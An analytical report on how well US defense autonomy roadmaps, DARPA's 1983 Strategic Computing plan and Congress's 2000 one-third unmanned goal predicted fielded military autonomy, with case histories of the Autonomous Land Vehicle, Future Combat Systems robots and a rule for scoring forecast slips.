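# How well official defense autonomy roadmaps forecast military AI

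## What a defense autonomy roadmap is and how its forecasts can be checked

A defense autonomy roadmap sets out when a defense ministry expects machines to take over military work that people now do, such as driving, flying, finding targets and fighting. It ties each future capability to a date or period, usually over a 25-year span. Most published examples are American. The Department of Defense published a series from 2001 onward, and the Army, Navy and Air Force wrote their own. Many of the dates have passed, so anyone can compare the forecasts with the equipment that military units received.

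Comparing a roadmap's forecasts with what later happened is complicated because officials have used "autonomous" for very different machines and mix predictions with ambitions and budget plans in one document. A technology can also be ready for years without any force buying it.

### Who writes them, and why they look 25 years ahead

The main author of these roadmaps is the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the civilian staff that oversees the armed services. Its *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Roadmap 2000-2025* (2001) calls itself "descriptive, not prescriptive" and compares itself to a highway map, with technologies as the routes and military needs as the destinations. Decisions about programs, including which aircraft to buy, stayed with the services and the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the senior officers who approve military requirements.

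The roadmaps are written for the people who make such choices. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* (2005), officials addressed the 2005 edition to the civilian heads of the services and the directors of two defense agencies, including DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. That edition, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005), was also meant to guide industry and "stimulate the planning process" inside the department.

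The 25 years come from the pace of military procurement. In 2001 the staff estimated that a capability takes about 15 years to get from a laboratory demonstration to an operational unit, and that engineers then keep improving the system for another 10. These 25 years make up one generation of aircraft.

The dates come mostly from extrapolation. The staff collected the shortfalls that regional commanders had reported, then drew trend lines for engines, sensors, data links and computer processors, modeled on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 12 to 18 months. For each task, they took the year when the trend line reached the required performance. The 2005 roadmap, for example, estimated that spotting sea mines in the surf from live aerial video would take a processor speed of about 1.8 terahertz, which the trend line reached between 2015 and 2020.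 The Navy planned to introduce its version of a new combat drone in the same years, so mine detection seemed a reasonable task for that aircraft. This procedure estimates when the processor will be available, but not when software will be able to recognize a mine or when anyone will decide to pay for it.

The main documents, by date of issue, are these:

- April 2001: the first aircraft roadmap, for 2000 to 2025.
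- December 2002: the second, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *UAV Roadmap 2002* (2002), for 2002 to 2027. (UAV stands for unmanned aerial vehicle.)
- August 2005: the third, for 2005 to 2030.
- December 2007: the *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032*, which put aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels into one plan, as Gilmore (2007), in *Report Reflects Future for Military's Unmanned Systems*, reported.
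- 2009, 2011 and 2013: three editions under the title *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap*. The 2013 edition was a report to Congress, according to Garamone (2013), in *DOD Looks 25 Years Ahead in Unmanned Vehicle Roadmap*.
- 2018: the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* (2017), for fiscal years 2017 to 2042.
- Plans of the separate services: the Navy's master plan for unmanned surface vessels (2007), the Air Force's flight plan for unmanned aircraft (2009), the Army's roadmap for unmanned aircraft (2010) and a roadmap for ground systems (2011).

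Grabowski and Rajkowski (2013), two researchers at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, included the service plans in their survey *Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy*. They reviewed more than 100 official documents and found only 14 that dealt with autonomy at any length.

### Unmanned, remotely piloted, automated, autonomous

*Unmanned* means only that nobody is on board. Between 1946 and 1948, decades before unmanned aircraft could be called intelligent, the Air Force flew B-17 bombers without crews into nuclear test clouds to collect radioactive samples.

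A *remotely piloted* machine is an unmanned machine that a person steers through a data link. The standard example is the Predator, the armed reconnaissance drone that the United States flew over Afghanistan and Iraq. Its pilot controls takeoff and landing by hand, but an autopilot follows waypoints in between, so even this aircraft flies partly by itself.

An *automated* machine carries out a program that people wrote in advance. DARPA's Condor, a high-altitude aircraft of the late 1980s, flew its missions this way from takeoff to landing. Its ground station had no stick or rudder for flying it manually.

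An *autonomous* machine chooses and carries out actions toward a goal without step-by-step direction. Grabowski and Rajkowski describe a November 2012 test in which an Army Black Hawk helicopter flew for two hours through mountains near San Jose, about 200 feet above the ground. It scanned the terrain with a laser, avoided obstacles, compared possible landing sites and landed in a forest clearing that nobody had picked for it.

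Officials did not always distinguish automatic from autonomous systems. The 2005 roadmap credits Condor with "fully autonomous flight". The 2011 edition, which Grabowski and Rajkowski quote, defines the terms more strictly: automatic systems follow a fixed program, while autonomous ones are "self-directed toward a goal" and can work out which information matters to a decision. By this definition, Condor was automatic. The difference matters for checking forecasts, because "autonomous flight" had already been achieved in the 1980s under the looser definition but was still being tested in 2012 under the stricter one.

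In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, called the effort to define autonomy "a waste of both time and money". The board preferred to treat any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous. That approach may work well enough for engineers, but it counts an ordinary autopilot as autonomous, so readers learn very little from a forecast that uses it.

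### The ten autonomous control levels

The Pentagon had its own ten-level scale for autonomy, called the autonomous control levels. The Air Force Research Laboratory devised it, and the directors of the services' laboratories adopted it. The chart in the 2005 roadmap gives only the labels in the middle column below; the right-hand column paraphrases them.

| Level | Label | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
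| 1 | Remotely guided | A person steers |
| 2 | Real-time health and diagnosis | The aircraft monitors its own condition |
| 3 | Adapt to failures and flight conditions | It compensates for faults and weather |
| 4 | Onboard route replan | It works out a new route by itself |
| 5 | Group coordination | Several aircraft coordinate their actions |
| 6 | Group tactical replan | The group changes its plan during a mission |
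| 7 | Group tactical goals | The group pursues a tactical objective |
| 8 | Distributed control | Control is spread across the group |
| 9 | Group strategic goals | The group pursues a wider aim of the campaign |
| 10 | Fully autonomous swarms | The group runs itself |

In 2001 the staff placed Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance aircraft and the most independent one the Air Force had, between levels 2 and 3. The Navy aimed to demonstrate level 7 by 2008, four or five levels above Global Hawk. The Air Force aimed to demonstrate level 6 by 2007, three or four levels above Global Hawk, and level 8 by 2013, five or six levels above it.

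Levels 1 to 4 of the ladder describe a single aircraft, while nearly every label from level 5 upward describes a group. A lone drone that picks its own targets and attacks them without asking anyone has no obvious level, although most people would call it very autonomous. War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* explains that "autonomy" covers three separate things: how people and machine share command, how complex the machine is, and what kind of decision it makes. A system can score high on one and low on another, so a single ladder misleads. *Autonomy Measures for Robots*, by Huang, Messina and colleagues, reported that there were no commonly accepted measures of how autonomous a robot is. The ten levels still matter because officials attached dates to them.

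### Forecast, goal and schedule

A roadmap contains three kinds of dated statement, often within a page or two of each other. The summary of the 2002 roadmap contains all three.

One kind of statement in a roadmap is a forecast of what technology will allow. The staff wrote that by 2012 the department would "probably" be operating F-16-sized unmanned aircraft able to attack enemy air defenses. They also wrote that by 2027 there "may exist" aircraft that change shape in flight.

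Another is the goal, something that officials want and are asking someone to do. The 2002 edition has 49 goals. Ten of them had priority, and the staff called these directive. Each of the ten had a responsible office and a due date. Under the first, a joint program office was to develop an unmanned combat aircraft and assess it for possible fielding by fiscal year 2010.

The third is the schedule, which lists what was already in the services' spending plans. The department had just over 90 unmanned aircraft in the field at the time and planned to have four times as many in 2010. The firmest dates are those of a program of record, an acquisition program with its own approved line in the defense budget.

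Forecasts, goals and schedules can fail for different reasons. A forecast fails when the technology is not ready, a goal when the responsible office misses it, and a schedule when a contractor runs late or the program loses funding. The combat aircraft of 2002 was the subject of both a forecast and a goal, so a reader who does not separate the two could count one failure twice.

The wording of a roadmap entry doesn't reliably show whether it is a forecast or a goal. For example, the 2005 roadmap lists "Field fully automated aerial refueling capability" for 2010–15. The entry is worded like an order, but it appears in a table of forecasts, and the staff explained that all years there are dates when capabilities are "expected to become available for fielding". The goals are in a separate section, and most of them have no date.

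Dyke Weatherington, deputy director of the Pentagon's planning task force for unmanned aircraft, made the same point to reporters in August 2005. He said the document was a "technology roadmap", "not a budget document", and did not direct "anybody to do anything". He added that the services had participated fully and agreed fairly well on its goals. Air & Space Forces Magazine, which reported the remarks, nonetheless described the contents as a "forecast and plan".

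Weatherington's remark is a fair defense against one complaint. If the technology arrived on time and no service bought it, the forecast was arguably right. But the remark doesn't cover the chart that assigns missions, from relaying communications to air combat, to periods. Its heading is "Introduction of UA into operations" (UA means unmanned aircraft), so the chart forecasts use, and the way to check it is to see whether units used unmanned aircraft for those missions.

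### A rule for scoring dated claims

One rule can serve for all these documents, whichever office wrote them. It takes a claim as worded, notes whether it is a forecast, a goal or a schedule, and looks for evidence that the capability was *fielded*, meaning that a force issued it to operational units for regular use. A test or a trial counts only as a *demonstration*. The *forecast window* is the period in which the capability was to become available. The claim then gets one of six outcomes:

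- On time: a force fielded the capability before the window closed.
- Late: a force fielded it after the window closed. The *slip* is the number of years from the end of the window to fielding.
- Demonstrated only: the window has closed, and someone has shown the capability in a test or trial, but no force has fielded it.
- Not fielded: the window has closed without fielding or a demonstration.
- Window still open: the closing date lies after December 2026, and no force has fielded the capability yet.
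- Too vague to score: the claim has no date, or nobody could say what would count as meeting it.

Suppose a navy's 2005 roadmap had promised "an unmanned boat that patrols a harbor and reports intruders without an operator steering it, 2010–15". If the navy issued such boats to its harbor units in 2013, the claim came true on time. If it issued them in 2019, the claim was late, with a slip of four years. If a boat did the job in an exercise in 2014 and then went into storage, the claim is scored as demonstrated only. If no such boat ever worked, the claim is scored as not fielded. If the window had been 2025–30, the claim would still be open. No evidence could settle whether a vaguer claim, such as that unmanned boats would "play a growing role in harbor security", had come true.

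Suppose that in 2013 the navy issued harbor boats that a sailor steers from the pier with a joystick. These boats would not fulfill the promise, which was for a boat that nobody steers, but the navy would probably announce that they did because they are unmanned. Most disputes over real cases are about whether a system matches the wording of the claim, so the definitions have to come first.

The 2005 capability chart places each estimated date in the middle of a five-year window, so the rule is lenient in counting from the window's end, which allows about two and a half extra years. It is stricter in requiring fielding where the forecast may have promised only availability. Fielding leaves public evidence in contracts, units and deployments, while "available" can mean almost anything short of that. The outcome "demonstrated only" preserves this distinction by marking cases where the technology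 may have been ready but the buyer was not ready to field it.

When a later edition repeats a capability with a new date, each edition's claim keeps its own window and its own score. Otherwise, a forecaster could erase a miss by reissuing the claim with a later date. If no force has yet fulfilled a claim, only its minimum slip is known. For example, a capability due by 2015 and still missing in 2026 is at least 11 years late. Leaving such cases out of the average slip makes the roadmaps look more punctual than they were.

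## DARPA's Strategic Computing plan of 1983

On 28 October 1983, more than 17 years before the first aircraft roadmap, DARPA published *Strategic Computing*, a ten-year plan to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason. Most of the dates in the plan were goals, because DARPA set them for research it would fund and manage itself. The agency planned to spend about $600 million over the first five years, including $50 million in fiscal year 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986.

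In *Strategic Computing* (2002), Roland and Shiman trace the program partly to a disagreement inside DARPA. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted to fund general research and see which uses emerged. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, believed that Congress and the services would pay only for products. Cooper prevailed, at a time when Japan had just announced its own program to build intelligent computers and President Reagan was raising defense spending. DARPA commissioned the history in 1992 but withdrew its funding before the book was finished. The account is independent, but it has gaps because Roland and Shiman never got full access to the agency's records.

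### Three applications and the computers they needed

Cooper's products were a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots called the Pilot's Associate, and a battle management system for a group of warships. According to *Computer technology*, a review of the history in Issues in Science and Technology, DARPA hoped the vehicle would interest the Army, the assistant the Air Force, and the battle management system the Navy.

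DARPA used "autonomous" strictly, for systems that could sense and interpret their surroundings, make a plan, act on it and communicate with people. The planners' example was a reconnaissance vehicle that could drive up to 50 km cross-country at speeds of up to 60 km/h. It would choose a route using a digital terrain map, change the route when its sensors found an obstacle, and use landmarks to find its position. On arrival it would identify and report targets.

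The Pilot's Associate would monitor the aircraft, track threats, revise the mission plan and talk with the pilot. The battle management system would estimate what the enemy intended, propose responses, simulate their outcomes and, once the commander chose one, write the operation plan for it.

All of this depended on computers that did not exist. To find its way, the vehicle needed an *expert system*, software that applies rules collected from human specialists. DARPA estimated that this system would need 6,500 rules and apply 7,000 a second. Expert systems in 1983 had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The planners estimated that vision would require 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while the most powerful conventional computers ran 30 to 40 million. They hoped to close the gap with *parallel computers*, which divide a task among many processors. The vehicle's whole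 computing system had to fit within 15 cubic feet and draw less than a kilowatt.

In the section on vision, the planners estimated that a trillion operations a second would be needed, 10 to 100 times their estimate in the section on the vehicle. If computing power doubles every 18 months, closing that gap would take five to ten years, about as long as the plan itself.

The plan's dated goals for the underlying abilities were these, by fiscal year:

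| Fiscal year | Vision | Speech | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Recognize simple terrain and crude objects | 100 words from one speaker in severe noise | Take commands and queries |
| 1988 | Match landmarks to a map in simple terrain | 1,000 words, adapting to the speaker, in low noise | Understand paragraphs on one military subject |
| 1989 | | 200 words from any speaker in severe noise | |
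| 1990 | Match landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain | | Hold a conversation about a planning task |
| 1992 | Perform reconnaissance in changing surroundings | 10,000 words from any speaker in moderate noise | |
| 1993 | | | Support several users and understand streams of text |

According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA set many of these targets with the three applications in mind. For example, the noisy speech tests represented conditions in a cockpit. The last vision goal describes the job of the finished reconnaissance vehicle, so 1992 is a fair end date for the vehicle forecast.

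According to Roland and Shiman, Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager who oversaw the applications, and a colleague asked experienced vision researchers what schedule would be reasonable for the vehicle's milestones. Kelly found their answers too conservative and, in his words, "sort of added twenty percent to them." The researchers objected, and the two sides settled on dates that Kelly thought too easy and the researchers still thought too hard. Kelly wanted demanding milestones to pull the research along, but he had no new evidence that the work would go faster, so the final dates were probably worse forecasts than the researchers' first answers.

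### What the vehicle could do

In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a 42-month contract worth $10.6 million. Its engineers built a white, eight-wheeled box 9 feet wide and 10 feet high, with a video camera at the front and racks of computers inside. Roland and Shiman describe these runs at the company's test site near Denver:

- May 1985: the vehicle covered 1,016 meters of paved road in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 km/h. DARPA allowed it to drive blind for up to a quarter of the time.
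- November 1985: it passed a test that required 10 km/h on a straight road and 3 km/h around a sharp curve.
- Summer 1987: with software from the company Hughes, it drove cross-country around gullies, bushes and rock outcrops, on a route that the software had picked from a digital map. No autonomous vehicle had done this before.
- November 1987: it reached 20 km/h on the road, averaged 14 km/h, and steered around plastic trash cans at up to 8 km/h.

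The vehicle passed these tests, but it was much further from the plan's goal than the passes suggest. Its top speed was a third of the planned 60 km/h. Its vision software worked one day and failed the next. Shadows, road repairs and low autumn sun reflecting off pebbles in the tarmac all caused errors. The University of Maryland wrote four successive road-following programs. One assumed flat ground, another could handle hills but not curves, and the one that could handle both ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

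The test schedule made things worse by leaving Martin Marietta's engineers little time to try risky new methods. They made more than 400 test runs in the two months before one demonstration. They also had few new methods to try, because DARPA had started the vehicle before the research that was supposed to produce them. Most of the university and company teams working on vision signed their contracts between January and August 1985, and three more joined in 1986. By then the vehicle had driven its first course with off-the-shelf parts.

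The day after the November 1987 demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers visited the site. One of them, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University, called the program "too much demo-driven". DARPA then dropped the milestones. The Army had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle and showed little interest, and one officer complained that a huge, slow, white machine would make an easy target. DARPA canceled the project in April 1988, a few days after Kelly left the agency.

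### The desert races of 2004 and 2005

Carnegie Mellon continued its self-driving research with its own series of vehicles, called Navlab. One of them, built on an Army truck, later reached 62 mph (100 km/h) on the highway. That is well above the speed in the 1983 plan, but DARPA had promised cross-country driving, which is harder than driving on a smooth, well-marked highway.

The DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles through the Mojave Desert, came closer to that promise. In March 2004 no vehicle finished the course of about 230 km (142 miles), and the best one, from Carnegie Mellon, stopped after about 12 km. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 212 km course. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours, an average of about 31 km/h.

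The demonstration came in 2005, 13 years after the plan's window closed, but the comparison isn't exact. The 2005 course was four times as long as the plan's 50 km drive, but the winner's average speed was about half the plan's top speed. Navigation was also easier in the race. DARPA gave each team a list of waypoints about two hours before the start, and the vehicles located themselves by satellite, whereas the vehicle in the 1983 plan was to choose its own route and navigate by landmarks. The racers also didn't have to find targets. A stricter judge could therefore put the delay at more than 13 years.

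No army fielded the race cars, so the 1983 claim counts only as demonstrated, and the 13 years measure the delay until a demonstration. It would be unfair to hold the lack of fielding entirely against DARPA, though, because its stated goal was to develop and demonstrate the technology.

The two races also show that the latest test result can be a poor guide to future progress. In March 2004 the best vehicle covered about 5 percent of the course. Vehicles finished the October 2005 race, much sooner than anyone extrapolating from the slow progress since 1983 would have expected.

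### The pilot's assistant and the Navy's planning tools

DARPA signed two teams for the Pilot's Associate in February 1986, paying Lockheed-Georgia's $13.2 million and McDonnell Aircraft's $8.8 million. Both companies added their own money, hoping for an advantage in the contest to build the Air Force's next fighter. The 1983 plan called for tests with combat pilots in full-mission simulators, then flights on research aircraft, and finally a comparison of pilots fighting with and without the assistant on instrumented ranges.

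Speech recognition did best. By 1987 Texas Instruments had installed a system on F-16 fighters that recognized 200 connected words, and pilots had tested it. The plan had set a goal of that vocabulary for 1989, although it also required the system to work for any speaker. The complete assistant did not get that far. The teams tried their systems in flight simulators, and Roland and Shiman write that the project produced some useful components before its cancellation. No squadron received an assistant like the one in the plan, so it can score no higher than "demonstrated only."

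The Pentagon's 2005 roadmap for unmanned aircraft blamed the failure on insufficient processing power, which was partly right. The 1983 planners had wanted the assistant to apply its rules about 100 times faster than existing technology allowed, and budget cuts later slowed DARPA's work on parallel computers. But Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought slow computers were a smaller problem than AI's lack of basic ideas, which more money could not guarantee. Roland and Shiman's evidence supports him. Researchers could write rules for one narrow task, but they could not combine methods for planning, handling uncertainty and sharing information into one general system. Faster processors would not have fixed this. The roadmap probably favored the hardware explanation because it dated future abilities by processor trends, and it even forecast when processors would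 match the human brain.

Battle management went better, mainly because the Navy wanted it. DARPA and the Navy set up a test site next to the Pacific Fleet's operations headquarters at Pearl Harbor, where officers used early versions of the tools with real data and told the developers what to change. The first tool, FRESH, monitored which ships were ready for duty and helped reassign them. The team installed a prototype in June 1986. By 1987 the Navy was using it routinely, and it took 90 minutes to do work that had taken the staff about 15 hours.

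A related system went to sea on the carrier *Carl Vinson* in 1986 and made a six-month tour in the western Pacific, but it could not keep up with events in real time. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearances, so the Navy removed the classified data before returning each version to them, and they had to guess what the knowledge base contained.

The Pearl Harbor program was to consist of five expert systems. Roland and Shiman conclude that battle management succeeded, and credit it with giving the Navy two systems that did useful planning and analysis. Whether the 1983 forecast came true depends on how literally the plan is read. The Navy fielded a readiness tool well before the program's ten years were up. It did not field the full system the plan described, which would infer the enemy's intentions, simulate battles, write the operation plan and correct its own rules after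 each phase of an engagement.

### How the program ended

Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, who had drawn up the 1983 plan together, all left DARPA in 1985. That December, Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which imposed automatic cuts to reduce the federal deficit. DARPA had planned to spend $150 million on Strategic Computing in fiscal year 1986 but had about $104 million available. The budget for parallel computers fell from nearly $40 million in January 1986 to less than $25 million in August, so some of the program's applications did not get the machines planned for them.

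Schwartz then moved the program away from its original goal. He compared pursuing AI to rowing to the moon, where adding rowers would not help. His office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, and he put any spare money into parallel computing. In 1989 Stephen Squires, who ran the parallel computer work, drafted a plan for a second phase, but DARPA never released it. The agency turned to high-performance computing for science and industry, and Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993 without a formal report to Congress on what it had achieved. By then DARPA had spent just over $1 billion on it.

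Budget cuts only partly explain the missed goals. Speech recognition and language understanding went through the same cuts, yet Roland and Shiman judge that they met or exceeded the plan's goals. Vision and expert systems, which had looked the most promising, disappointed the most. In 1983 DARPA had called the progress in expert systems "perhaps the most stunning" of the recent advances. Its planners had good reason to be impressed by results on narrow problems, but those results were a poor guide to how the methods would work on larger ones.

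### Did the spending pay off elsewhere?

Defenders of the program can point to benefits beyond its three applications. DARPA estimated in 1988 that the program had helped produce about 100 doctorates in computer science. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) credits the Autonomous Land Vehicle with the next major advance in outdoor self-driving.

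The best-known example is DART, a planning tool that helped the US military schedule the movement of troops and cargo for the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman write that DART "is said to have" contributed enough to the war to justify everything that Strategic Computing spent on AI, but they don't say who made this claim or how it was calculated. DARPA has made a bigger claim, that DART repaid 30 years of the agency's investment in AI. DARPA funded the tool and had reason to value it highly, so the claim is weak evidence without a published calculation. The claim that Roland and Shiman report also covers only the program's AI spending, not the whole billion dollars.

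DART was probably a success, which fits with the Navy's experience at Pearl Harbor, where expert systems also proved useful for planning. But DARPA added DART after the 1983 plan, so its success is a reason to think better of the spending but not to trust the plan's dates.

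## Congress's one-third goal and the Army's ground robots

Twelve years after DARPA canceled its self-driving vehicle, in which the Army had shown little interest, Congress tried to create the demand by law. In October 2000 the U.S. Congress, in *Public Law 106–398*, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2001, made it "a goal of the Armed Forces" to have one-third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 and one-third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. (Deep strike means attacking targets far behind the enemy's front line.)

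Congress set no penalty for missing these dates. It asked the Secretary of Defense for a report by the end of January 2001, with cost estimates to 2030, and it reserved $100 million for DARPA's joint projects with the services.

### What would have met the goal

Most people who later quoted the goal left out the definitions in section 220. These made the goal easier to meet than it sounds, because remotely controlled machines counted along with autonomous and semi-autonomous ones, but also narrower, because a force had to be able to recover the machines and send them out again. A vehicle at level 1 of the Pentagon's ten-level scale, with a person steering it all the way, would have counted.

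For aircraft, the fleet consisted of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft that the Air Force planned to have in 2010, plus at least 30 unmanned aircraft able to get through working enemy air defenses. A mixed fleet is one-third unmanned when it has half as many unmanned aircraft as manned ones. The Air Force had roughly 70 F-117s and B-2s in 2000, so the goal came to about 35 drones. That is a small number, but no country had yet fielded a drone of that kind.

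For ground vehicles, Congress counted only those that the Army would buy through Future Combat Systems, a planned family of new vehicles. It excluded the tanks and troop carriers that the Army already owned. This limit was soon forgotten, even by the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office, which bought ground robots for the Army and Marine Corps. The office's *Unmanned Ground Systems Roadmap Addendum* (2012) described the goal as one-third of "all ground systems", which would also include supply trucks.

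### The National Academies' dates

Congress set its one-third goal without asking whether the technology would be ready. The National Academies examined that question for ground vehicles in a 2002 study for the Army. The study committee described four hypothetical robots, each needing more autonomy than the one before, and estimated when the technology for each could be ready.

| Example | Job | Autonomy needed |
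|---|---|---|
| Searcher | Explore buildings and tunnels | A soldier steers it remotely |
| Donkey | Carry supplies for a small unit | It follows a leader or a marked route |
| Wingman | Accompany a crewed combat vehicle | It drives and carries out assigned tasks by itself |
| Hunter-Killer | Find and attack targets as part of a group | It works with other robots over a network, and people keep minimal control |

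An Army task force concluded in early 2002 that a vehicle of the Donkey's class could join Future Combat Systems by 2009, and one of the Hunter-Killer's class by 2025. The committee's own most optimistic schedule also put the Hunter-Killer in 2025. This agreement is weaker evidence for the date because the committee's chair and three of its members had served on the task force.

The committee hedged these dates heavily. It assumed that researchers would close every gap on time, including those it called difficult and risky, and it left out work on engines, weapons and communications. The Army had not yet decided what its robots should do, so the committee concluded that Future Combat Systems had no coherent plan for building them. The committee did not expect highly autonomous vehicles in the program's first version.

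The committee rated the technology as less mature than the demonstrations suggested because researchers were testing their vehicles in good weather, on known ground, with the hard obstacles cleared away and nobody trying to jam or blind the machines.

Congress's deadline for its one-third goal was ten years earlier than the committee's date for the most capable vehicle. The two dates are compatible only because Congress's goal allowed remotely controlled vehicles.

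### The robots of Future Combat Systems

The Army began developing Future Combat Systems in May 2003, with Boeing as lead contractor. It planned to link new vehicles, drones and sensors through one network so that soldiers in lightly armored vehicles could find and hit an enemy before the enemy saw them.

By 2009 the plan had four types of unmanned ground vehicle: a small scouting robot, a light armed robot, and two versions of a larger machine called the MULE, one for carrying equipment and one for clearing mines. The Army had deferred a fifth, a heavy armed robot, in 2007. The plan also had nine types of crewed vehicle, so four of its 13 types, or 31 percent, were unmanned. That was close to Congress's goal of one-third, at least when counting types rather than vehicles.

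Even without delays, the Army's schedule was too late to meet Congress's 2015 deadline. The Army planned to decide on production in 2013, which left two years to build and issue a fleet, and it planned to continue development until 2017.

Auditors from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress, reviewed the program every year. Their main concern was that the Army had started before the technology worked. They measured this by *technology readiness level*, a scale from 1 to 9. At level 5 a component works in a laboratory. At level 6 a prototype works in conditions resembling real ones, and at level 7 a prototype with the form of the finished product works in a realistic setting. Pentagon policy preferred level 7 before a program began developing a product. In GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009), the auditors set out how many of the program's critical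 technologies had reached each level, with the Army's projections for later years:

| Date | Level 7 or higher | Level 6 | Level 5 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program start, 2003 | 0 | 10 | 42 |
| August 2006 | 1 | 34 | 11 |
| July 2007 | 2 | 30 | 12 |
| January 2009 | 3 | 37 | 4 |
| Design review, 2011 (projected) | 6 | 38 | 0 |
| Production decision, 2013 (projected) | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Over more than five years, three technologies reached level 7. The Army then projected that 38 more would reach it in the two years after 2011. Part of the earlier progress came from the Army removing some technologies from the list, which shrank from 52 to 44.

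This outcome was foreseeable from public data. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) found that weapon programs that began with immature technology had exceeded their first estimates of development cost by an average of 34.9 percent, compared with 4.8 percent for those that began with mature technology. Ambitious programs probably run into other trouble too, so immature technology may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference was a good reason to doubt the schedule of a program that had no technology at level 7 when it started.

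The robots had ordinary engineering problems. The MULE was too heavy, and its designers needed about ten months after the December 2007 design review to resolve this. The small scouting robot ran for at most 5.4 hours on a battery, short of the required 6. These faults look fixable, and they did not end the program.

Secretary of Defense Robert Gates ended Future Combat Systems because of its crewed vehicles. According to the Congressional Research Service (2009), he thought their design did not reflect what the Army had learned from close fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Army canceled the program in June 2009, when its estimated cost was $159 billion. The cancellation also ended both versions of the MULE and the fleet to which Congress had tied its ground goal.

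### The navigation system that outlived its vehicles

One part of the program, the Autonomous Navigation System, survived for two more years. General Dynamics Robotic Systems was building this package of sensors, computers and software for as many as 13 types of vehicle, some of them crewed. It was meant to let a vehicle follow a road, another vehicle or a walking soldier. After 2009 the Army planned to put the package on a new robot that would counter roadside bombs, but it canceled both in 2011.

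By then the company had finished about 90 percent of the hardware and 75 percent of the software, according to GAO's *Cancellation of the Army's Autonomous Navigation System* (2012). In demonstrations, vehicles carrying the system avoided obstacles and followed a leader across varied terrain at moderate speeds, but they did not reach the speeds the Army required. The unfinished software was for the hardest abilities, driving faster and following a soldier safely, and the system never went through independent testing.

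The task force's forecast of a follower vehicle by 2009 scores as "demonstrated only", because in 2019 the Army was still preparing a one-year trial of 70 cargo trucks that could follow a lead truck. The forecast of a Hunter-Killer by 2025 scores as "not fielded", though the committee's date assumed a well-funded effort that the Army never made.

The Army said it cancelled the General Dynamics system in 2011 because progress "did not warrant continued investment". That judgment rested partly on a ten-day study in which robotics experts compared the system with six others, including Google's driverless car, and found nothing unique in its basic navigation. However, the experts held no field trials and did not use test data. The commercial vehicles in the comparison had driven almost entirely on paved roads, while the General Dynamics system had driven off-road, which was what the Army had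 wanted it for. The study shows that the system's simple abilities were easy to replace, but it is weak evidence about the difficult ones.

The stronger reason was that the Pentagon had not approved a need for the system. GAO found no validated requirement for an autonomous ground vehicle after Future Combat Systems ended, despite several attempts to write one. The Army had also shifted its priorities to a carrier that could fly with air assault troops and haul their equipment. Dropping the robot and its navigation system freed about $2.5 billion in planned spending for fiscal years 2013 to 2017.

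### Scoring the two halves

The aircraft half of the goal scores as "not fielded". The Air Force had plenty of armed drones by 2010, but the Predator and the larger Reaper were slow and easy to detect on radar, so they could not get through working air defenses as section 220 required. The Joint Unmanned Combat Air System, which was to supply suitable aircraft, had ended in 2006. The Air Force retired the F-117 in 2008, which left about 20 B-2s and made the one-third goal much easier to reach, because Congress's minimum of 30 drones would then have been more than half the fleet. In 2026 the Air Force still has no fleet of drones that can get through such defenses, so this half of the goal is at least 16 years late.

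As the deadline approached, the Pentagon made a bigger promise. In its 2006 defense review, it called for a new long-range strike aircraft by 2018 and said that 45 percent of the future long-range strike force would be unmanned, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In 2009, Gates stopped work on the next bomber. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2010), he wanted a better understanding of the requirement and the technology before beginning a new one.

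The ground half also scores as "not fielded", with a slip of at least 11 years. The only Future Combat Systems ground vehicle that the Army issued to combat brigades was a small scouting robot, which reached a brigade of the 1st Armored Division in 2011. Congress clearly did not have a battery-powered scout that a soldier can carry in mind, although counting it as a "ground combat vehicle" would make the qualifying fleet 100 percent unmanned under a literal reading of the definition. Nobody in the Army seems to have argued for counting it.

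On 21 April 2015 Heidi Shyu, the Army's acquisition chief, conceded that the Army would fall well short of Congress's one-third goal, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. She called the goal "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult.

Both of her reasons hold up but are incomplete. According to the National Academies, basic remotely controlled ground vehicles already existed in 2002, and Congress would have accepted them. The technical difficulty arose because the Army chose to pursue robots that had to drive themselves cross-country. The Army could in principle have bought many simple remotely controlled vehicles instead, but none of its units had a use for them as fighting vehicles. The Pentagon also put little central money toward the goal. Its joint fund for ground robots held about $11 million in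 fiscal year 2012, according to the Department of Defense's *Joint Robotics Program* budget sheet, although the services also spent their own money.

### The robots that troops did get

While the planned robots stalled, soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan were using thousands of small ones to inspect and disarm suspected roadside bombs. The best known were the PackBot and the TALON, tracked machines with cameras and a mechanical arm. An operator controlled the robot by radio from a safe distance. According to the Pentagon's 2011 roadmap, about 8,000 ground robots had been used in the two wars.

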